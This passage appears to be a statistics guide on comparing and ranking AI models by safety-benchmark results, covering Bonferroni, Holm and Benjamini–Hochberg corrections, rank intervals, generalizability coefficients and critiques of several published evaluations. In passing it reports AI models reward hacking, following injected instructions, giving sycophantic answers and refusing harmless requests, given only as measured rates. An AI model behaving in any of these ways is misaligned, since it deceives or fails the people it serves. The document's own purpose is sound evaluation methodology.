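The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a family, meaning a set of tests that someone treats as a unit. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests in the family. The verdict on a single result therefore depends on who draws the boundary. Suppose models X and Y differ on the prompt-injection benchmark with a p-value of 0.002:

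| Who asks | Tests in the family | Threshold | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer choosing between X and Y for one use | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| X's developer, comparing X with seven rivals on this benchmark | 7 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| A customer comparing X and Y on all benchmarks | 17 | 0.0029 | Yes |
| A tester ranking all eight models on this benchmark | 28 | 0.0018 | No |
| A tester publishing all rankings | 476 | 0.0001 | No |

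Developers have an incentive to define the family narrowly when they want to advertise a lead and widely when they did badly. A reasonable rule is that the family includes every comparison that the person making the claim could have reported as the finding. If X's developer searched all 476 results for a win, the family has 476 tests, even if the advertisement mentions only one. A family of one is legitimate if the developer named that comparison before the results existed. Readers can still use different families for the same table under this rule, so a publisher should give the uncorrected p-values along with the corrected verdicts.

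### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a tester compares X and Y on six benchmarks and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The tester then compares them with thresholds that depend on the correction used.

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Prompt injection | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
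| Privacy | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Manipulation | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Bias | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Chemical misuse | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five differences are significant. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/6 and keeps only reward hacking.

Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares each one with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still left. Reward hacking passes at 0.05/6 and prompt injection at 0.05/5. Privacy fails at 0.05/4, so the procedure stops there and finds two significant differences.

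The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value and moves up the list, comparing the p-value in position i with 0.05 × i/6 until one passes. Chemical misuse and bias fail, but manipulation passes because 0.030 is below 0.0333. The procedure then declares a difference for manipulation and the three comparisons above it, including privacy, even though privacy missed its own threshold.

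Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. Holm's guarantee holds because, if k of the tests have no real difference behind them, at least those k tests are still left when the procedure makes its first false claim, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%. Bonferroni doesn't require independent tests, because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never greater than the sum of their chances. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) incorrectly write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that it implicitly assumes independence.

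Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. If a tracker uses it at the 5% level and declares 100 differences, about five or fewer should be false on average. The original proof assumes independent tests, and later work extends it to some kinds of dependence. If there are no real differences, every finding is false, and the procedure limits the chance of any finding to 5%, as Holm's method does.

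### When a missed difference costs more

All three corrections make real differences harder to find. If a single test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a gap, a Bonferroni correction reduces that power to 37% over 28 pairs and to 14% over 476 tests. Restoring 80% power takes twice as many scenarios for 28 pairs and 2.8 times as many for 476 tests.

A safety regulator may reasonably care more about missing a real difference than about a false finding. If it wrongly suspects that a model is less safe than its rivals, the developer has to pay for another round of tests, but if it misses a real difference, the public uses the less safe model. A correction for multiple tests mainly protects the developer from an unfair accusation.

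Testing in two stages reduces the conflict. The regulator first flags every pair with an uncorrected p-value below 5%, then tests the flagged pairs on new scenarios. If there were no real differences, the regulator would flag about 24 of the 476 tests in the first stage, and on average fewer than one of these would be significant again in the same direction.

No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary if a developer must pass every test. Suppose a regulator requires X to be non-inferior to the market leader on all 17 benchmarks, with a 5% error rate on each. If X is unacceptable on even one of them, it passes that one at most 5% of the time, so its chance of passing them all is also at most 5%. But a good model with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all 17 only about 2% of the time if the results were independent.

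### Ranks are estimates

Corrected tests between pairs can also show how uncertain a rank is. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, construct confidence intervals for ranks in two steps. They compute intervals for the differences between one competitor and each of its rivals, wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at the same time with 95% probability. They then count the rivals that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse. Among m competitors, the rank lies between

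1 + (number clearly better) and m − (number clearly worse).

Their example ranks five American commuting zones by how well children from poor families do later in life.

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated rank | 95% interval for the rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
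| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Linton is clearly better than Trenton, and Albany is clearly worse, but Trenton could be better or worse than either Gordon or Jordan, so its rank is between 2 and 4. Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise. Similarly, a developer whose model went through thousands of runs can have an uncertain rank because a rival's model went through only fifty.

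Rankings also require choosing a family of comparisons. An interval for one model's rank needs only the comparisons that involve that model, while intervals for all models' ranks that are correct at once need every pair. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that computes both kinds of interval and the set of competitors that could be among the best few. In the example above, four zones could be among the top two.

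Long rankings tend to be less informative. Mogstad and colleagues found that the ranks of the 50 most populous commuting zones were fairly certain, but that in the national ranking they could rarely tell whether a zone was relatively good or bad. They also re-examined a Seattle experiment that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods in the top third for upward mobility, and found that those neighbourhoods were not statistically better than the others. Similarly, a company that only buys models from the top third of a safety leaderboard could be choosing models that are not statistically safer than the rest.

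Bootstrap intervals for ranks are easy to compute but unreliable when competitors are nearly equal. If two models are equally safe, one may still score better by chance, and the bootstrap treats that gap as real. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested this in simulations, counting an interval as correct only if it contained all the ranks that tied models share. When there were ties, the bootstrap intervals were correct 66% of the time, while intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction were correct 98% of the time. Near-ties are common at the top of a safety ranking, where several careful developers have low unsafe rates.

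Rank intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on a knowledge test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. The models were clearly distinguishable when each of the 570,000 answers per model counted as a separate observation. When each subject counted as one observation, which allows conclusions about new subjects, the average gaps between the models were the same, but the intervals overlapped and three models could each have held fourth place.

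*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a range for a model's rank on a future benchmark by combining its rank intervals from existing benchmarks and cutting off the extremes. With 17 benchmarks, there is hardly anything to cut off. Even the most cautious combined interval, which runs from the best to the worst rank that any of the 17 intervals allows, is guaranteed to contain the new rank with a probability of only about 84%. The guarantee also assumes that the benchmarks are a random draw from all the benchmarks that matter.

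#### Checking a ranking while it is still running

Testers often check a leaderboard while results are arriving and stop when the order seems clear, but each check adds another chance of a false finding. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulated evaluations.

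Their alternative uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed share of it on every scenario that one particular model will do better than the other. If that model isn't better, the gambler's money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Testers can therefore check the gambler's money after every scenario without exceeding that 5% limit.

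This approach needs more evidence to reach the same level of certainty. In the earlier paired example, X failed alone on 12 scenarios and Y failed alone on 3. A gambler betting against X would finish with about 5.6 units, averaged over the five stakes that Khosravi and Huo use by default, although McNemar's test gave a p-value of 3.5%. Correcting for all pairs raises the threshold further. A Bonferroni version for eight models requires 1,120 units, though Khosravi and Huo's own method can need less because it uses the logical links between pairs. Their guarantee also requires a fixed list of models, whereas public trackers keep adding new releases.

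### The leader's score is too good

The top-ranked model is probably less safe than its score suggests, because a low measured unsafe rate partly reflects luck. Suppose eight models all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and each goes through 500 independent runs. The standard error of each measured rate is about 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the eight scores will be about 3.6% and the worst about 6.4%. If testers repeated the evaluation, the leader's score would tend to rise towards 5%.

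This also favours developers with many models. If a developer has five equally safe models and testers rank it by its best score, that score will be about 1.1 points too low on average, while a developer with one model gets no such advantage.

Mogstad and colleagues treat estimating the leader's true value as a separate problem from estimating its rank. Bonferroni and Holm corrections don't solve the first problem, because they change the threshold or the width of the interval but not the score. The simplest remedy is to test the leaders again on new scenarios and publish only the second score.

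### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues want to replace corrections with a better model of the data. In a hierarchical model, the true values of the competitors are themselves draws from a common distribution, and each estimate moves towards the average of all of them. In the simplest version,

pooled score = w × own score + (1 − w) × average score, with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the spread of the true rates between models. Suppose the average unsafe rate is 5% and both τ and the standard error are 2 points, so w is 0.5. If X scores 3% and Y scores 7%, their pooled scores are 4% and 6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, while its standard error falls only from 2.8 to 2.0. The comparison has become more cautious without any correction. If testers reduce the standard error to half a point, w rises to 0.94 and the scores hardly move.

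Gelman and colleagues argue that corrections for multiple comparisons address the wrong error. They are designed to prevent finding a difference where none exists, but two different AI models almost certainly don't have exactly the same unsafe rate. The errors that matter are calling the less safe model safer and exaggerating the gap between them. Pooling the models' estimates reduces both errors and also pulls the leader's lucky score toward the average.

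A programme for premature babies at eight sites illustrates how corrections reduce the number of significant results. The programme had a significant effect at seven sites without correction, at six with control of the false discovery rate, and at five with Bonferroni. It is odd that the conclusion about a site should depend on the number of tests, because whether the programme worked there is a question about the babies at that site.

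However, pooling relies on assumptions that are questionable for AI safety. A bell curve poorly describes Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates, which run from 0.8% to 62.8%. More seriously, pooling makes the worst models look better. In the example above, a model that scored 15% would get a pooled score of 10%. That is sensible if its bad result was mostly bad luck, but a safety tester is looking for the model that doesn't resemble the others. A developer's score would also depend on which other developers are in the comparison, so a company could fairly object that its rate rose because Grok was added.

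Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more heavily on the statistical model. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as still unclear, but notes Gelman and colleagues' view that hierarchical models avoid the problem. Pooled scores are probably better for ranking models with similar safety results, but testers should use the raw rate and its upper limit to decide whether a model is too dangerous.

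### Twenty models and no significant pair

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) ranked 20 commercial models using a tool from his employer, Aymara AI. The tool wrote 25 prompts for each of ten domains, such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy, and a model from the same company judged the answers. Contreras removed 24 prompts with inconsistent verdicts, leaving 226. The average share of safe answers ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R.

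Contreras used each model's ten domain scores as its data. An analysis of variance, which tests whether all the models' averages could be equal, gave a p-value of 4%. Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing all 190 pairs, found no significant difference between any two models. The results are compatible, because the data can show that the models aren't all equal without showing which ones differ. Given the standard errors in this analysis, the best and worst of 20 equally safe models would be about 30 points apart on average, and Tukey's test requires a gap of about 41 points for significance.

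The discussion then describes a top tier of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and suggests that their position may reflect factors such as Anthropic's focus on safety and OpenAI's feedback from users. Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences between pairs of models to the small sample and expects a larger one to confirm the differences. The ten best scores all belong to these four companies, but Contreras grouped the companies after seeing the order, and the reported tests don't support any boundary between tiers. The explanations for the order are guesses that the study didn't test.

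Sample size only partly explains why the test missed differences between models. The analysis also didn't account for all the models facing the same prompts. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy, and the test counted this difference between domains as noise. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to remove it, as pairing does. The ratio of the variation between models to the remaining noise (the F statistic) then rises from 1.7 to about 6.4, and the gap that Tukey's test requires falls from about 41 points to about 21. Roughly 30 of the 190 pairs of models differ by more than that. This count is approximate because the method assumes equal noise in all domains, and the scores vary much more in some than in others.

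Those pairs support part of the claim about tiers, because in each one the safer model comes from one of the four companies in the top group and the less safe one from a company outside that group. But they make up less than a third of the 100 possible pairs between the two groups. Google's two models, at 78.5% and 75.5%, are significantly better only than Command R, and are not significantly different from Mistral's models or Grok 3. The study therefore shows that some models from the top group are safer on this test than some of the weakest models, but not that Google belongs to a safer tier than Mistral or xAI.

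### Forty-five pairs of guardrails

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails, which are models that classify requests as safe or harmful, on 1,445 prompts. Young compared them in pairs using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data. Ten guardrails make 45 pairs, so Young used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/45 = 0.0011. The best guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, and its lead over each of the other nine was significant (p < 0.001).

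Only nine comparisons support that claim, but the threshold for all 45 pairs is the right one because Young identified the best guardrail from the same data, and any of the ten could have come first. The nine results establish which guardrail ranks first on these prompts, but not the order of the other nine. The guardrails in fourth, fifth and sixth place scored 62.4%, 60.7% and 59.9%, which may well be too close to rank.

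Qwen3Guard's narrowest win was over WildGuard-7B, which scored 82.8%. The lead was 2.5 points, or 36 prompts. With a lead of that size, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 only if the two guardrails disagreed on fewer than about 120 prompts. WildGuard would then have made at least four fifths of the mistakes that Qwen3Guard made. That is possible if the same prompts are hard for both, and readers could check it if the number of disagreements for each pair were published.

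Young also analysed the 145 prompts written for the study separately from the 1,300 that came from public datasets. On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard classified 33.8% correctly, while Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, which ranked sixth overall, classified 51.0% correctly. The correction for 45 tests limits the risk that Qwen3Guard's overall lead was due to chance, but it can't establish whether the lead would hold on different prompts.

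## How much the choice of benchmark matters

Running the original prompts more often would not have revealed Qwen3Guard's weakness on the new ones. Part of the error in a ranking is noise within a benchmark, which shrinks as testers add scenarios and runs. Another part is disagreement between benchmarks, because one model may really be safer than another on one benchmark and less safe on a second. Extra runs measure that disagreement more precisely but don't reduce it.

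### Variance components

Suppose three models have these unsafe rates on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 6% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Prompt injection | 3% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Privacy | 14% | 10% | 21% | 15% |
| Bias | 25% | 31% | 34% | 30% |
| Average | 12% | 15% | 18% | 15% |

X has the best average, but Y is safest on misuse and privacy. To measure the effect of such reversals, statisticians split the variation in the table into variance components. One component, σ²(model × benchmark), describes how far each result departs from the value predicted from the model's and benchmark's averages. X is 3 points below the overall average of 15%, and prompt injection is 5 points below it, so the prediction for X on prompt injection is 15 − 3 − 5 = 7%. X scored 3%, which is 4 points better. The squares of all 12 departures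 add up to 112. Dividing by 6, the number of departures that can vary freely, gives σ²(model × benchmark) = 18.7.

σ²(model) measures how much the models' average scores would differ over all benchmarks of this kind. The variance of the three averages is 9, but part of that comes from disagreement among benchmarks that remains after averaging over four of them. That part is 18.7/4 = 4.7, which leaves σ²(model) = 4.3.

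The differences in difficulty between benchmarks are much larger, with a variance of about 110. They don't affect the ranking, because a hard benchmark raises every model's unsafe rate. But they matter to anyone who treats Y's 15% as its general unsafe rate, since four other benchmarks might have given 30%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) separates relative reliability, which concerns rankings, from absolute reliability, for which every component counts as error.

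### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, turns these components into one number:

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × benchmark) / number of benchmarks).

In the example, G = 4.3 / (4.3 + 18.7/4) = 0.48. This is the expected correlation between two teams' average scores if each team chose its own four benchmarks of the same kind. A value of 1 would mean that the benchmarks agree perfectly about the differences between models.

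Suppose each rate in the table comes from 300 independent scenarios. Noise within the benchmarks accounts for about 4 of the 18.7. Adding four more benchmarks with 300 scenarios each would raise G from 0.48 to 0.65, while running unlimited scenarios on the existing four would raise it only to 0.54.

The formula also gives the number of benchmarks needed for a reliable average. If four benchmarks give G = 0.25, then σ²(model × benchmark)/4 must be three times σ²(model), so the interaction variance is 12 times σ²(model). Reaching G = 0.8, a common target for psychological tests, would take 48 benchmarks, because 12/n must equal 0.25.

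| Number of benchmarks | G | Chance that the average puts two models in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 17 (as in Gray Swan's tracker) | 0.59 | 78% |
| 24 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 48 | 0.80 | 85% |

The last column assumes normal distributions and two models picked at random, so a coin toss would be right half the time. The 48 benchmarks must also be comparable to the first four. For example, translations of one benchmark into 48 languages would mostly repeat the same disagreement, while benchmarks for unrelated behaviours might add more disagreement.

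Whether disagreement between benchmarks counts as error depends on the question. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that when a model works especially well with one harness, this is useful information for someone choosing a system to deploy, but error for someone ranking models independently of harnesses. Similarly, a company that wants an agent to read its email should look at prompt injection, where X beats Y by 12 points, and can ignore G.

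### How far safety benchmarks agree

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 18 models on three benchmarks for agents and found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. If that figure were typical, an average score would have to cover about 14 benchmarks to reach G = 0.8. But correlations from small groups of models are unreliable. With seven models, the same researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

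Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report even less agreement. They ran 12 models on AgentHarm (harmful requests), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (both prompt injection) and ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to reach a target). Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones, was 0.10. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking.

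That conclusion depends heavily on AgentDojo. Attacks there succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet none of the three failed any of the 50 InjecAgent cases, which test the same kind of attack. Among the 11 models with complete results, Grok 4.20 did best on AgentDojo, at 40%, but worst on every other benchmark. The AgentDojo score is "1 − security", so if the security value already measures the share of successful attacks, the column is reversed. Li and colleagues argue that capable agents follow injected instructions too, and that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workspaces, but a reversed column would rank them just as consistently. If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19. Reversing the column raises it to about 0.56, which would be significant agreement (p ≈ 1%). Until someone checks the scoring, the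 study is weak evidence either way.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides the broadest evidence. It compared 48 benchmarks after excluding four that hardly separated the models and four that were sensitive to answer formatting. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations, even with others in the same group. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging a score for refusing harmful requests with one for answering harmless requests cancels much of the difference between models.

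BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, illustrates one source of this disagreement. One kind of question states only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Still, weak correlation between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because "safety" may cover several unrelated qualities.

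Rewording questions seems to matter less for rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions in ability tests lowered scores considerably but left the models' order fairly stable.

### Six models, four benchmarks, four configurations

David Gringras, a physician at Harvard, compared the effects of benchmark, harness and answer format in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which he revised in October 2026. He tested DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks:

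- BBQ, with 800 items;
- TruthfulQA, with 817 questions on common misconceptions;
- 500 items from XSTest and OR-Bench, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones;
- 500 items on sycophancy.

Each model answered the items in four configurations. In one, it received the question directly. In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

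Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 runs. Most of the excluded runs were the 2,000 Gemini sycophancy runs, which the service had mistakenly answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. The rest were mainly empty answers.

Gringras registered his hypotheses, scoring rules, statistical model and 2-point equivalence margin before collecting data, and he publishes a list of his departures from the plan. He added Mistral as a sixth model and replaced the planned mixed model with a simpler regression. A configuration error halved the planned limit on answer length for the three harnesses. The items he had registered as a sycophancy test turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so he added real sycophancy items in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new items, but all 600 came from the main study. These changes are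 substantial, so the results are less strictly confirmatory than those of a study that followed its preregistered plan.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were equivalent to direct questions within the margin. Map-reduce was worse partly because it dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

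The averages hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average across models changed by 0.4 points.

#### What the variance shares mean

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation between individual verdicts each factor explains.

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
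| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Harness × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Harness | 0.5% |
| Model × harness | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The paper emphasises that the benchmark explains 33 times as much variation as the harness. That ratio is mostly irrelevant to a ranking, because the benchmark's 15.1% share reflects only that some benchmarks are harder than others. With direct questions, for example, the models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ items and 33.8% of sycophancy items. The comparison between model × benchmark (1.9%) and model (1.5%) is more important, because it shows that a model's advantage on a particular benchmark matters at least as much as its general advantage.

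The generalizability coefficient for the average over the four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras also counts disagreement between harnesses as error, but most of the error comes from the model × benchmark component. He projects a coefficient of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses, almost the same as the 0.50 from the simple formula.

The calculation uses only five models because Gemini has no valid sycophancy results. With so few models, other reasonable analyses give very different answers. The last column below applies the simple formula to each analysis.

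| Analysis | G | Benchmarks needed for G = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 0.25 | 48 |
| All six models, with a method that allows gaps | 0.37 | 27 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 9 |
| Data before the exclusions | 0.00 | No number is enough |

Three benchmarks would be enough at the upper end of the main interval, and no number would be enough at the lower end. The study's five models and four benchmarks are therefore too few to tell whether the average is reliable or to establish that 48 benchmarks are necessary. The uncertainty about reliability is a good reason not to base a release decision on the average.

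In an earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported G = 0.000 and called separate reporting for each benchmark "a mathematical necessity". His revision claims only that the data can't settle the matter. G is zero again when he includes the excluded runs, so runs that should not have counted contributed substantially to the original result.

#### Multiple choice and open answers

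Even the same benchmark can give different results when different groups run it. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different scores. According to Gringras's earlier account, they traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how long it let answers be.

To measure the effect of format, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

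| Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety questions, the format changed the score by about 5 to 20 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in the earlier account, so the size of that gap also depended on corrections to the analysis.

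The comparison changes both the answer format and the scoring method, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open ones. Gringras originally argued that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on the control questions too. In the revised paper, Gringras accepts that the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on only some of them. The control with facts about AI had ten questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so it can't rule out much. But in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept in predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate (0.275 against 0.138).

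The leader on the sycophancy questions also changed with the question format. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 gave non-sycophantic answers 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. With open questions, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. Each figure covers 70 questions, which every model answered with and without a simple harness. If the repeated answers add little information, each 15-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, before any gain in precision from pairing the models' answers by question.

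On the main study's sycophancy items, which were also multiple choice, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% with direct questions, so the choice of items may have put GPT-5.2 ahead in the smaller experiment. The evidence that format affects models unequally is stronger, since open questions raised Opus's score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by only 2.9. An effect that uneven can easily reverse a close ranking, even if this reversal was partly due to chance.

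#### The specification curve

A specification curve repeats the analysis for each combination of reasonable analytical choices and shows all the results in order. Gringras combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of counting unreadable answers, which gave 18 analyses. Map-reduce reduced the odds of a safe answer in all of them, by between 27% and 49%. ReAct had a significant effect in 12 of the 18 and the critic in 15, so a researcher could have chosen an analysis to show that either one did or did not have a significant effect.

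A wider specification curve covered 384 analyses, 256 of which included map-reduce. Map-reduce reduced safety in 249 of those 256, and the reduction was statistically significant in 233. Because these analyses share most of their data, they can't count as 256 independent confirmations.

Gringras listed 29 kinds of choice in advance, but the main curve varies three of them and the wider curve varies nine. A curve also doesn't reveal mistakes that all its analyses share. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras's code counted the pronoun "I" as answer option I, which created a false gap of 48 points. He found the mistake by reading the answers.

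#### One author and one of the tested models

Gringras is the only author, and he built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Small decisions about prompts or reading answers may have favoured that model. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items, and Opus was also a second judge for a sample of answers, including some of its own. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the small effects of the other harnesses are no longer significant.

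Removing Opus can't show whether the software gave it an advantage over other models, so Opus's position is less certain than the effect of map-reduce. Gringras published the code and asks for an independent replication with software built on another model. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so the results may not apply to tests for dangerous capabilities or deception.

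### Whether to publish one overall score

A composite score, usually a weighted average of several benchmarks, can be meaningful even when the benchmarks agree poorly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* points out that the five signs combined in the Apgar score need not correlate with each other. The Apgar score summarises a fixed list of things that doctors care about, and a safety score can do the same. If the four benchmarks are the complete list of what matters, their disagreement isn't error, and a low G is no objection to the composite. G becomes relevant when someone uses the average as evidence about safety in general.

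A composite is also useful because a buyer who has to choose one model will weigh the benchmarks somehow, and published weights are easier to criticise than private ones. In the invented example, Y's average is better than X's only if misuse and privacy, where Y is better, together get more than three quarters of the weight (assuming the weight is split evenly within each pair of benchmarks). A reader can therefore disagree with equal weights and still accept that X ranks above Y.

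Averaging benchmark scores with equal weights doesn't give the benchmarks equal influence. In Gringras's study, the best and worst models differed by 38.0 points on sycophancy but only 6.6 on BBQ, so BBQ hardly affects the order of the averages. Dividing each score by its benchmark's range across models would even out their influence, but one point on BBQ would then count as much as nearly six on sycophancy. The weights would also change whenever a new model extended a range.

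Missing benchmark results can distort a comparison more than badly chosen weights. Gemini 3 Pro has the study's highest pooled rate of safe answers to direct questions, 89.6% against 85.2% for Opus 4.6, but its figure omits sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. Without sycophancy, Opus's rate is about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

The most serious objection to averaging is that good results can offset bad ones. A model that never gives a biased answer but helps with half of all requests for biological weapons would have an average unsafe rate of 25% on those two tests. So would a model that fails a quarter of the time on each, although hardly anyone would consider the two models equally dangerous. Weighting by severity reduces the problem, but nobody has reliable figures for the harm of each failure.

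Gringras rejects a composite score and proposes a table of safe rates for each benchmark and harness, which is the safer default. Adding a composite to such a table is defensible if the publisher fixes the weights before seeing the results, includes only models with complete results, and sets separate limits for the worst harms. Because the four benchmarks hardly agree, the publisher should name the composite after what it averages rather than call it "safety".

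### Several models from one developer

Ranking developers adds another source of variation, because models from the same company differ. Testing three models gives only three observations of a developer, however many times each model is run. If the rates of a developer's models have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of three has a standard error of 6/√3 = 3.5 points, even if testers know each model's rate exactly.

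Gray Swan's reward-hacking table lists three models each for Anthropic (4.1%, 4.1% and 14.1%) and Google (8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%). The averages are 7.4% and 29.8%, a gap of 22.4 points. If each model had 125 independent runs and a tester pooled them by company, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 17 to 28 points. If the tester instead treated each model as one observation, the standard error would be 17 points, and with so few models the 95% interval would extend about four standard errors to either side of the gap, from about −46 to 91 points.

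Both intervals are correct, but they apply to different claims. The narrow one applies to the average of these six models on the tested scenarios, while the wide one applies to claims about the developers, such as that Anthropic's training methods produce more honest agents or that its next model will cheat less than Google's. Someone who says that one developer is safer than another usually means something closer to the second kind of claim.

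The wide interval is calculated as if a company's models were independent draws from those it might have released. They aren't quite independent, because successive models often share training data and methods, so three versions of one model may provide less information than three unrelated models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* therefore grouped its 53 models into 31 families and resampled whole families when it calculated confidence intervals. Models also improve over time, so a company that happens to have an old model in the table looks worse. Comparing models of similar age and price removes some of that unfairness but leaves even fewer observations.

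A mixed model with one term for the developer and another for each of its models can use all the results together, but it can't make up for missing data on a developer's models. xAI has only one entry in Gray Swan's table, so its 50.9% can't be used to estimate how much xAI's models differ. The result is strong evidence about Grok 4.7 on that benchmark, but a claim about xAI as a developer would need results from more of its models.

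## Conversations of many turns and tests with tools

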